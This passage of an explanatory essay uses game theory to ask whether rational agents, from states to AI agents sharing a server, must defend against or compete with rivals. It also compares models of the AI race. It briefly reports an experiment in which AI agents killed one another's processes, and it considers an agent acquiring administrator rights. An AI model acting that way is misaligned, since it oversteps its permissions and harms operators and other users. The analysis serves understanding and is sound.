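# Must a Rational Agent Defend Itself Against or Compete With Its Rivals?

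## What does it mean to say that a rational agent must defend itself or compete?

Political theorists have long asked whether parties with no authority above them are bound to arm, compete or fight. The usual example is two neighbouring states, each of which looks after its own safety because no government can enforce their promises. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this can leave every state worse off than it could be, even if all of them would be content to keep things as they are. Researchers now ask the same question about AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with little supervision. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect such agents to encounter one another more often as companies deploy them. They add that conflict remains possible even if each agent faithfully serves the person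 it acts for, because those people may want different things.

The claim is that a rational agent with a rival must defend itself and, in the end, compete. Most of these words have a technical meaning, and "must" has at least three.

### Rational agents

An agent is anything that has aims and uses its beliefs to pursue them. A person is an agent, and for the purposes of the theory, a firm, a state and a computer program are too. An agent has beliefs in this sense if its choices depend on how likely it takes various things to be, whether or not it has an inner life.

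"Rational" is a fairly modest word in this setting. Someone is instrumentally rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Which ends she has is left open. Expected utility theory makes the idea exact for choices under uncertainty. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities $U(o)$ of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability $P_A(o)$ that the act leads to it:

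$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, or any of the highest if several tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this through for a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain and leaving it gives 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now let the three outcomes be worth 4, 2 and 8. Their order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips. So it matters how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, and not only which it prefers. (A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of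 Rational Choice* (2022), calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it.)

The theory doesn't require agents to be selfish. Someone may prefer to die rather than let his child die, and his utilities will reflect that. An agent that cares whether its rival does well will have different utilities from one that doesn't, and both can be rational.

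The theory also takes the agent's beliefs as given, whether or not they are true. The entry on instrumental rationality describes a person who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic is consistent with her aim and her belief, but on one standard view she has no reason to do it. Similarly, an agent that strikes a harmless neighbour it mistakes for an attacker may be acting consistently with its aim and belief, yet on that view have no reason to strike.

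### Rivals, and what an agent can do about them

A rival is another agent, hostile or not, whose success can reduce one's own. For example, two programs that need the same processor are rivals even if neither has the goal of harming the other.

An agent takes a defensive posture when it makes itself harder to harm by measures that do not in themselves harm the rival. Jervis's examples from private life are putting bars on windows, avoiding dark streets and moving to a safer neighbourhood, which give only criminals reason for alarm. An agent takes a competitive posture when it aims to gain at the rival's expense. Pre-emption is attacking first because one expects an attack. Jervis thought that the temptation to pre-empt grows with vulnerability, since a state that cannot survive a first blow has less reason to wait to see whether one comes.

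These are easy to distinguish in theory but sometimes hard to distinguish in practice. Jervis recounts that Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Whatever the British intended, any navy of that size also threatened every other state with a coast to raid or a trade to cut off. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its safety make the other side less safe. Bars on a window don't create this problem the way a fleet does. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* became influential largely for this idea. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) says the idea explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

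### Two agents on one server

Suppose two AI agents run long jobs on the same server. Each can either restrain itself or attack by shutting down the other's processes. They choose at the same time, without knowing what the other will do.

If both restrain themselves, both jobs finish and each agent gets 4. An agent that attacks a restrained rival has the machine to itself, but it spends effort on the attack and may break something that both were using, so it gets 3. If both attack, both jobs run poorly and each agent gets 2. An agent that restrains itself while its rival attacks loses its job and gets 0. A similar conflict arose in an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where AI agents with incompatible tasks wrote scripts that found and killed one another's processes.

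In the table, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the option that best serves an agent's aims, given what it expects the others to do. If the agent expects restraint, its best response is restraint, which gives it 4 rather than 3. If it expects an attack, its best response is to attack, which gives it 2 rather than 0. A dominant strategy is an option that is a best response whatever the others do. This game has none, so the agent cannot choose by looking only at its own payoffs and must also form a view of what its rival will do.

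A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the others. Nobody can then do better by switching alone. Mutual restraint passes the test, since an agent that switched would drop from 4 to 3. Mutual attack passes as well, since an agent that switched would drop from 2 to 0. The two lopsided cells fail, because the agent on 0 would rather have attacked. So the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning definite choices without any randomising. (There is a third in which both agents randomise with suitable odds.)

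Both agents prefer the equilibrium with restraint, but mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack can do no better than attack. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* starts from the point that intelligent agents can act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* acknowledges that when a game has more than one equilibrium, the idea of equilibrium no longer gives an obvious answer to what the players should or will do. Something outside the payoff table has to lead both agents to expect the same thing.

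Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted away by a rabbit. Jervis ranks the outcomes for states in the same order as the server payoffs. Mutual disarmament is best, followed by being armed while others are not, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed among armed neighbours.

Suppose instead that attacking a restrained rival yields 5 rather than 3. Attack is then better against a restrained rival (5 versus 4) and remains better against an attacking one (2 versus 0), so it is dominant. The only equilibrium is mutual attack, at 2 each, although both agents would prefer the 4 each from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis writes that if it is played only once, the only rational response is to defect, meaning to refuse to cooperate.

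He also notes that the prisoner's dilemma contains offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. The original payoffs lack the offensive incentive, because no agent on the server gains by attacking a rival that would have left it alone. In that game, an attack can be rational only as pre-emption, when the agent expects to be attacked.

Much therefore depends on which game the agents are in, and it is easy to describe the wrong one. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer, W. G. Nicholson, compared three cases, in which Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, or both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, better for Britain. He never mentioned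 the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The same omission on the server would delete the top left cell. Without the 4 in that cell, the only remaining result of restraint is 0, and attack looks like the only sensible choice.

The table leaves out purely defensive options. An agent that backs up its work, or locks its processes so that its rival cannot stop them, in effect replaces its 0 in the table with a higher number. That number partly determines how much confidence the agent needs in its rival before restraint is the better choice.

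### Three senses of "must"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article begins with a hunter who has lost sight of her partner, and it asks what she should do and what she will do. "She must go for the hare" could answer either question. It could also mean, more loosely, that nobody could blame her if she did.

That loose reading describes a rational permission, which means the agent can take the option or leave it without being irrational. Ties create permissions, such as when a shopper chooses between two equally good cans of beans. Uncertainty about a rival may create them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), some philosophers think that the same evidence can permit slightly different degrees of confidence, and others reject this. If the first group is right, two agents with the same evidence about the same rival could reasonably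 act differently, one attacking and the other holding back. A general who argues that any sensible state would have armed may have shown only that arming was permissible.

A rational requirement is stronger. An agent is required to take an option if, given its aims and beliefs, it would be irrational not to. Suppose that an agent on the server cares only about the payoffs in the table. It is required to attack if it is certain that its rival will attack, and to hold back if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Neither requirement comes from rivalry itself, because the rival is there in both cases.

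The claim may also be a prediction that the agent will in fact attack. Rapoport (1992), in *Game Theory Defined*, held that a normative theory can prescribe a rational decision but that its results do not apply to descriptions or predictions of how people will decide. For example, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices, but this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* criticizes research on decision making for often conflating the two kinds of statement. Rapoport's distinction is probably too strict. A normative theory does predict what an agent will do if the agent is rational and we know its aims and beliefs, but we have to find out those facts about the agent separately.

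### Where the necessity belongs

Even a correct claim about what rationality requires can lead to a logical mistake. Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, illustrates it with his brother Paul, who has two sons. If a man has two sons, he has to have at least one. It doesn't follow that Paul has to have a son, since he might have had no children. The words "has to" apply to the whole conditional sentence, but English tends to attach them to its second half.

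The same slide turns a modest claim about rivals into a grand one. Let $S$ stand for "the agent is rational, cares only about the payoffs in the table and is certain of an attack", let $A$ stand for "the agent attacks", and read $\Box$ as "necessarily". Then this much is true:

$$\Box(S \rightarrow A)$$

If $S$ also holds, it follows that the agent attacks, but not that it necessarily attacks ($\Box A$). Moving from "necessarily, a rational agent in situation $S$ attacks" to "a rational agent necessarily attacks" drops the condition that the agent is in $S$. A rational agent might never be in that situation. It might expect restraint, face other payoffs, or care about the rival's job as well as its own. Whoever runs the server can therefore prevent attacks by changing the situation, without making the agents less rational.

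Aims and beliefs raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires him to intend the killing. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality requires only that he not hold this aim and belief while refusing to intend the killing. He can give up power, reconsider whether killing is the only way, or form the intention. On the "narrow-scope" view, his aim and belief do require him to form the intention. Defenders of this view argue that the wide-scope view treats unlike responses as equally rational, such as acting on a judgement and dropping it because one has no intention of acting on it.

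The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives a harder case, in which the man can change neither his aim nor his belief. Even on the wide-scope view, he can then comply only by intending to kill. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that people always ought to be coherent. But it does little to show that rational agents must attack their rivals, because on either view the requirement applies only to an agent that already has the aim and the belief.

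### The argument as a chain

With these terms in hand, the argument that rational agents are driven to compete can be laid out as a chain:

1. An agent perceives another agent as a rival.
2. Defence is therefore rational for it.
3. Defence leads to competition.
4. Rational agents therefore compete.
5. Actual agents therefore compete.

Each link needs its own support. A proof that defence is rational, for example, leaves it open whether defence will lead to competition.

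## When does fear of a rival make defence or attack the rational choice?

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that fear makes it rational to attack, and not only to defend oneself. In *Leviathan* (1651), he asked how people would live if no common power kept them in awe. He argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others, so everyone has about the same hope of getting what he wants. If two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Anyone who plants or builds must expect others to join forces and take what he has produced, and the invaders then face the same danger from someone else.

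Hobbes called this distrust "diffidence", and he thought the most reasonable protection against it was "anticipation", which meant mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. He listed diffidence as one of three causes of quarrel, along with competition, which makes people invade for gain, and glory, which makes them fight for reputation. Only diffidence makes people attack out of fear, but the other two add to that fear. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be glad to live "at ease within modest bounds", but Hobbes thought they could not survive for long by defence alone and so had to expand too.

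Hobbes writes that conquest for the sake of safety "ought to be allowed", which makes it a permission rather than a duty. In the next chapter he distinguishes a right, which leaves someone free to act or not, from a law, which binds them. His fundamental law is to seek peace as far as one has hope of obtaining it, though he does not say how much hope is enough. One may use all the advantages of war only when that hope fails.

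Realists, who explain world politics by states' pursuit of power and security, apply similar reasoning to states. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, great powers can hurt one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, survival is each state's main goal, and states think sensibly about how to survive. He concludes that the safest state is one too strong for anyone to challenge, so great powers should look for chances to gain at their rivals' expense.

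Defensive realists accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Kenneth Waltz held that states want security more than power, and that a state which grows too strong frighten others into combining against it. Charles Glaser, who wrote *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, argues that cooperation is sometimes the best way for a selfish state to protect itself. The absence of a world government is constant, he points out, while the danger it creates varies a good deal from case to case. (Alexander Wendt goes further and denies that anarchy by itself makes states distrustful.)

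### How much trust restraint needs

The server example puts a number on Hobbes's "hope". Let $p$ be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of $4p$, and attack has one of $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Restraint is better when

$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

This threshold depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. Let $a$ be the loss from attacking a rival that would have held back, here 1, and $r$ the loss from holding back against a rival that attacks, here 2. If $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when $p > r/(a+r)$.

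This exposes a gap in the offensive realist's argument. It may well be true that no state can be certain of another's intentions, but doubt makes attack rational only when there is enough of it. At 90 percent confidence, an agent on the server still does better with restraint, which is worth 3.6, than with attack, which is worth 2.9.

Mearsheimer reasonably replies that survival is at stake. If an agent caught off guard loses far more than its job, so that its payoff falls from 0 to −97, then $r$ is 99 and restraint requires 99 percent confidence. Few states have ever had grounds to trust a neighbour that much. But fighting can be ruinous too, and this lowers $r$, which measures how much worse it is to be caught off guard than to fight. If mutual attack wrecks most of the server and leaves each agent only 0.5, while the payoff for being caught off guard is still the original 0, then $r$ is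 0.5 and restraint requires only one-third confidence.

The defensive realists' point about opposition affects the other term, $a$. Suppose other users of the server gang up on anyone who attacks without provocation, so that attacking a restrained rival yields 2 instead of 3. Then $a$ is 2 and the threshold drops to one half. Much of the quarrel between the two schools is therefore about the size of $a$ and $r$. These values can differ from one pair of rivals to the next, so they can't be derived from a general theory of anarchy.

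If attacking a restrained rival yields 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold disappears. An agent with these payoffs would attack even a rival it trusted completely, so fear is not what makes its attack rational.

### How a little hostility can spread

So far $p$ has been assumed. But the rival is also deciding whether to attack, and its decision depends on what it expects the agent to do. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a fight in this way. His example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

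The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) tests the idea with numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each player, a surprise attack 0.5, a mutual attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each player also has some known chance of attacking when he shouldn't, whether through irrationality, error or some hidden taste for it. One might expect these chances to feed on each other, and they don't. If both are 20 percent, restraint is worth 0.64 against a player who means to hold back and attack is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If both are 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 percent. Below that, neither player has reason to shoot on account of the known risk, both can see this, and there is nothing further to fear. (With the payoffs from the server, the switch comes at one third.)

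In Schelling's analysis, fear could spiral if the players were nervous, because each fright made a shot more likely whether or not anyone chose to fire. It could also spiral if a committee made the decision and more of its members voted for war as the danger grew. If a single calculating player decided, a spiral required another cause, such as an unreliable warning system.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found another route. In their model two states decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, $c$, and knows only the range from which the other's cost comes. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that doesn't build while its rival does loses $d$. A state that builds pays $c$, and if it is the only one to build it also gains a small advantage $\mu$. If $q$ is the probability that the rival builds, a state does best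 to build when

$$c \le (1-q)\,\mu + q\,d.$$

A state whose cost is below $\mu$ will build whatever its rival does. All the others would rather that nobody built.

Take $d = 10$ and $\mu = 0.05$, and let costs range evenly from 0 to 5. One state in a hundred then has a cost below 0.05 and is sure to build. The rest can reason as follows:

1. My rival builds with a probability of at least 1 percent. By the formula, any state with a cost below about 0.15 should therefore build, and that is 3 percent of states.
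2. My rival can work this out too, so it builds with a probability of at least 3 percent. Now any state with a cost below about 0.35 should build, which is 7 percent.
3. The same step, taken again and again, gives 15 percent, then 31, then 62, then everyone.

In this model, the arms race is certain even though 99 states in 100 would have preferred mutual restraint and none of them made a mistake. This result gives a precise form to Hobbes's remark about the few who love conquest. It also corrects Jervis, who attributed such spirals partly to the participants' failure to understand them. The states in the model arm because they understand the spiral perfectly.

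This differs from Schelling's result because the states vary in type. Schelling's players share one threshold, so a small risk crosses it for all of them or for none. Here, each group of states that decides to build is large enough to make the next most nervous group build too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this continues until every state builds if $F(c)\,d \ge c$ for every possible cost $c$, where $F(c)$ is the share of states with a cost of $c$ or less. They call this the multiplier condition.

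The chain breaks if there is a gap in the range of costs. Suppose 1 percent of states are still hostile but all the others have costs above 3. At the first step, any state with a cost below 0.15 should still build, but only the hostile states have costs that low, so the danger stays at 1 percent and everyone else holds back. The chain also fails to start if one side is not hostile and its preferences are common knowledge. The multiplier condition requires quite a lot of uncertainty, so two states with a fairly good idea of each other's costs don't meet it.

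The theorem shows that fear can spread among rational agents, under conditions that often wouldn't hold among agents who have long known each other. It also assumes that agents reason through many steps. A state that stopped after three would estimate the danger at about 15 percent, and most states in the example would still do better to hold back at that level.

### What talk can do

Two frightened states might tell each other that they mean no harm. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the messages have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. It looks useless here because every state, hostile or not, wants its rival unarmed and so has reason to send whatever message will calm the rival. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the arms race still happens with certainty under an obvious scheme in which the tougher states all say "Hawk" and the gentler ones all say "Dove".

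The scheme that works is odder. It divides the states into three groups by their cost of building.

| Group | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs, including the hostile states) | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Holds back if the rival also said Hawk, otherwise builds |
| Normal (highest costs) | Dove | Holds back if the rival also said Dove, otherwise builds |

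No group gains by changing its message. A very tough state most wants its rival to be unarmed, and sending "Dove" gives it the best chance of that. A normal state wants to stay out of arms races, and sending "Hawk" would draw it into more of them. A fairly tough state mainly wants to avoid being caught unprepared, and sending "Hawk" lets it know exactly what its rival will do.

The fairly tough states matter most because they were the middle of the chain. Once they have identified themselves, a state that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. This leaves a gap between the two types, like the one in the example above, so fear cannot spread from the very tough states to the normal ones.

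If hostile states are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. But they must be very rare. With the numbers used above, solving the model's equations gives mutual restraint about 68 percent of the time when one state in a hundred is hostile, and 96 percent of the time when one in ten thousand is.

The scheme also requires that both sides can talk as well as act, and that the trouble comes from doubt about preferences, since talk cannot repair a faulty warning system. Talk also does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer attack anyway. Even when the scheme works, very tough states sometimes arm against normal ones that trusted them, and Baliga and Sjöström show that this must happen under any successful scheme. Nothing guarantees that states will settle on the good scheme. They may ignore each other's messages, or reach another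 equilibrium in which restraint prevails only about half the time.

History is similarly mixed. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 to stop the race in battleships, but Germany took a hard line and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler's government agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's but did not intend to keep to it. Both sides may have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) gives threatened states options beyond backing down or standing firm, such as seeking new allies or striking first, and finds that an adversary's cheap talk can change these states' beliefs about its intentions.

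### When an agent can guard itself

All of these models leave out purely defensive options, such as backing up one's work and locking one's processes. Suppose an agent on the server can guard itself this way and, after subtracting the effort, gets a payoff of 3.5 whatever the rival does.

| Confidence that the rival will restrain itself | Restraint | Attack | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
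| 75% | 3.0 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 2.95 | 3.5 |

Guarding always yields 3.5, so it beats attack, which never yields more than 3. Restraint beats guarding only when $4p > 3.5$, that is, when the agent is more than seven-eighths confident that its rival will hold back. An agent that is half convinced its rival will attack would have struck first in the original game, but now it should lock its processes and get on with its job. Rationality requires it to defend itself, and competing would be a mistake.

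If the rival has the same option and the same payoffs, attack is never its best choice either. An agent that knows this and trusts the rival to reason properly can expect no attack, so it can go unguarded and get the full payoff of 4. If the rival might be hostile or careless, guarding is the better choice when the chance of an attack is more than one in eight.

The result depends on guarding being effective and using few resources. If guarding yields only 2.5, it is still the best choice when an agent's confidence is below one half, but attack is best between one half and two-thirds. Guarding must yield more than 2⅔ to rule out pre-emption at every level of confidence. A guard that meets this threshold can still fail to prevent attacks motivated by greed. If attacking a restrained rival again yields 5 and guarding yields 3.5, attack beats guarding whenever confidence is above one half, so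 a greedy agent attacks the rivals it trusts and guards against those it fears.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which determines how much a guard requires and how well it works. The second is whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one, which determines how the rival will react to the guard. When attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, even states content with what they have must behave like aggressors, a situation Jervis calls doubly dangerous. When defence has the advantage and the postures look different, the dilemma more or less disappears. If defence has the advantage but the postures look alike, states may still alarm one another, though each can often protect itself without making the other unsafe. If attack has the advantage but the postures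 look different, a peaceful state can avoid alarming others and will have some warning when a neighbour prepares for war.

Beliefs about these variables can be as dangerous as the facts. According to Jervis, the continental powers in 1914 thought that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage, so even a state that preferred peace felt great pressure to attack. The war showed that defence was much stronger than they had thought.

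Offensive realists object that the same weapons usually serve for both defence and attack, and Baliga and Sjöström agree that in practice there is little distinction. On the server, locking one's own processes is plainly defensive, but obtaining administrator rights to do so is less clearly defensive, because the same rights would let the agent kill its rival's processes. A rival that saw the request, halved its confidence and had no guard of its own would do better to attack, at 2.5 against 2. Glaser replies that one should consider a weapon's net effect when both sides have it, not whether both sides own the same kind. This test is sensible, but frightened governments may miscalculate the net effect.

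By the same logic, Schelling concluded that a player can gain by making its own surprise attacks less effective, or by paying for its enemy's alarm system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent protection is a force that can survive a first strike. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (2005) argued that working with a potential enemy to prevent surprise attacks can be part of a serious military policy, because it may improve one's own position.

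An agent can also reassure its rival by doing something that an aggressor would avoid. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled states that cannot tell whether they face a "greedy" rival, which wants war, or a "security seeker", which wants peace. His 1997 model runs over several periods, and a state's early decisions about arms give its rival evidence of which type it is. His later work on reassurance concerns "costly signals", which are gestures that a peaceful state would be willing to make but a greedy one would find too burdensome or dangerous.

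A reassuring gesture has to reduce what the agent could gain by attacking, because a greedy agent would otherwise make any fixed sacrifice that a peaceful one would. In the server example, suppose that the rival will attack unless the agent reassures it. A peaceful agent that wins its trust goes from 2 to 4, while a greedy one goes from 2 to 5, so the greedy agent has more reason to make the sacrifice. Deleting the tools that kill other processes would work, because a peaceful agent gives up nothing it meant to use against a peaceful rival, and a greedy agent that did the same would no longer be a threat. The risk is that the rival attacks anyway and the agent, now unable to hit back, gets 0 instead of 2. An agent that has already locked its own processes runs much less of this risk, so a good guard makes it safer to build trust.

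### Why models of the AI race disagree

Several recent papers apply this reasoning to states or firms competing to build AI more capable than people. They reach opposite conclusions from similar worries.

People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. These are the server's original numbers with the 3 and the 4 swapped, which makes racing the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view. They argue that racing adds several risks of catastrophe, that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. They grant that racing may be warranted against a rival certain to race,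 but they find such certainty implausible.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises behind a race to superintelligence lead to an assurance game, in which states would race only if they expected others to do so. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to bomb or sabotage the project before it is finished. A system able to overpower other states would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. These risks make winning look much less attractive.

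The sharpest disagreement is between two papers from May 2026. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to race. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the first system deployed is safe, $V$ the prize for deploying it, $I$ the cost of doing so and $D$ the damage to everyone if it is unsafe. If the winner takes everything, the leader and the follower get

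$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = -(1-\pi)D.$$

The term with $D$ appears in both expected payoffs and cancels, so leading is better whenever $\pi V > I$. For example, with $\pi = 0.5$, $V = 10$, $I = 1$ and $D = 100$, the leader expects −46 and the follower −50. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, they expect −496 and −500, and leading is still better by 4. Tan calls the range of cases in which a rational player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as $D$ grows. The incentive to lead is stronger if each player believes it is more careful than its rival. A player that puts its own chance of safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 expects to gain a further tenth of $D$ by going first.

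Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that a catastrophe would strike both sides, yet they find that a large enough one makes a pause the best response. A state in their model either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety, with no risk if it wins. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

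| Assumptions | Pausing is best against a pausing rival if the cost exceeds | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if the cost exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, the only equilibrium is a race. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on trust. Above the higher threshold, pausing is the dominant strategy.

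The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither deploys, much as Nicholson's memorandum left out the case in which neither empire built a railway. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so the rival will accelerate by default. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, under the assumptions in the table's first row, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, and it wins safely. The risk of catastrophe therefore still affects the choice. If the 18 percent were zero, a state facing a racing rival would run the same risk whether it paused or raced, so the risk would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model.

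Each assumption is extreme. A state that stops work has little chance of finishing first, and a pause seldom removes all risk, so Roussel and colleagues probably overstate the case for unilateral restraint. But Tan's result holds only if a player's restraint doesn't affect when or how carefully its rival deploys. If a pause by one side makes the other even somewhat slower or safer, $D$ no longer cancels, and a large enough catastrophe can again make restraint rational.

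## If fighting wastes resources, why would rational rivals not reach a bargain?

The two agents on the server could attack, hold back or guard themselves, but they couldn't negotiate over how to share it. Most real rivals can divide what they are fighting over, and a fight usually destroys part of it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this makes war between rational states harder to explain than theorists had assumed. Even if a state expects to gain more from a war than it loses, a theorist still has to explain why it and its enemy didn't find a settlement that both preferred to fighting.

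Suppose that A and B dispute 100 units of processor time. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units whoever wins. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than a fight.

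Fearon uses the term "bargaining range" for the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If $p$ is A's chance of winning and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' losses from fighting, all measured as shares of the prize, A's share in such a division runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. The width of the range is $c_A + c_B$, the total a fight would waste. Making A stronger moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning is 0.9 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.

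Fearon points out that anarchy, the lack of a world government, means nothing stops states from fighting, but doesn't by itself explain why they can't settle. He says the same of arguments from the security dilemma.

His result needs three assumptions: there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be split finely enough. He then looks for reasons rational rivals might still fight. He finds two convincing, private information and the inability to commit, and doubts a third, a prize that cannot be divided.

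### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.35 instead of 0.6. B now expects 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 from a fight, while A still expects 50. Together they want at least 105 units, but only 100 are available, so no split satisfies both. With these losses from fighting, the range of acceptable splits disappears once B's estimate of A's chance falls below 0.4, because the disagreement then adds more to their combined demands than the 20 units that peace would save.

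Following the economist John Harsanyi, Fearon holds that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so if two rational rivals disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. Each should then distrust its own estimate, and both could gain by sharing what they know. A full explanation must also include why they don't share it.

Rational rivals may fail to reach a bargain when one side has information that it can't convincingly or safely share, as in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

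War is possible even if both sides agree on the odds, because A may not know how much a fight would hurt B. Suppose that B's loss from fighting is 10 with probability 0.4 and 30 with probability 0.6, and that A can make a single demand, which B must accept or fight. B would let A have up to 70 if its loss is 10, and up to 90 if its loss is 30. A is therefore certain to get 70 if it demands 70. If it demands 90, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 90 and a 40 percent chance of a fight worth 50 to it, for an average of 74. A should therefore demand 90, despite the 40 percent chance of war.

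B can't prevent this by saying it is tough, since a weak B would say the same. Fearon shows that, under broad conditions, A will make the same demand whatever B says. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more believable, but often because they create a real risk of war.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and it compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The example supports this, since the model gives a 40 percent chance of war and whether war occurs depends on which type of B is present.

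Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, raises the more serious objection that ignorance alone does not explain why rivals fight. If it did, learning about the enemy should bring a settlement closer. Yet some civil wars continue long after both sides have a good idea of each other's strength, and in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

### When one side is growing stronger

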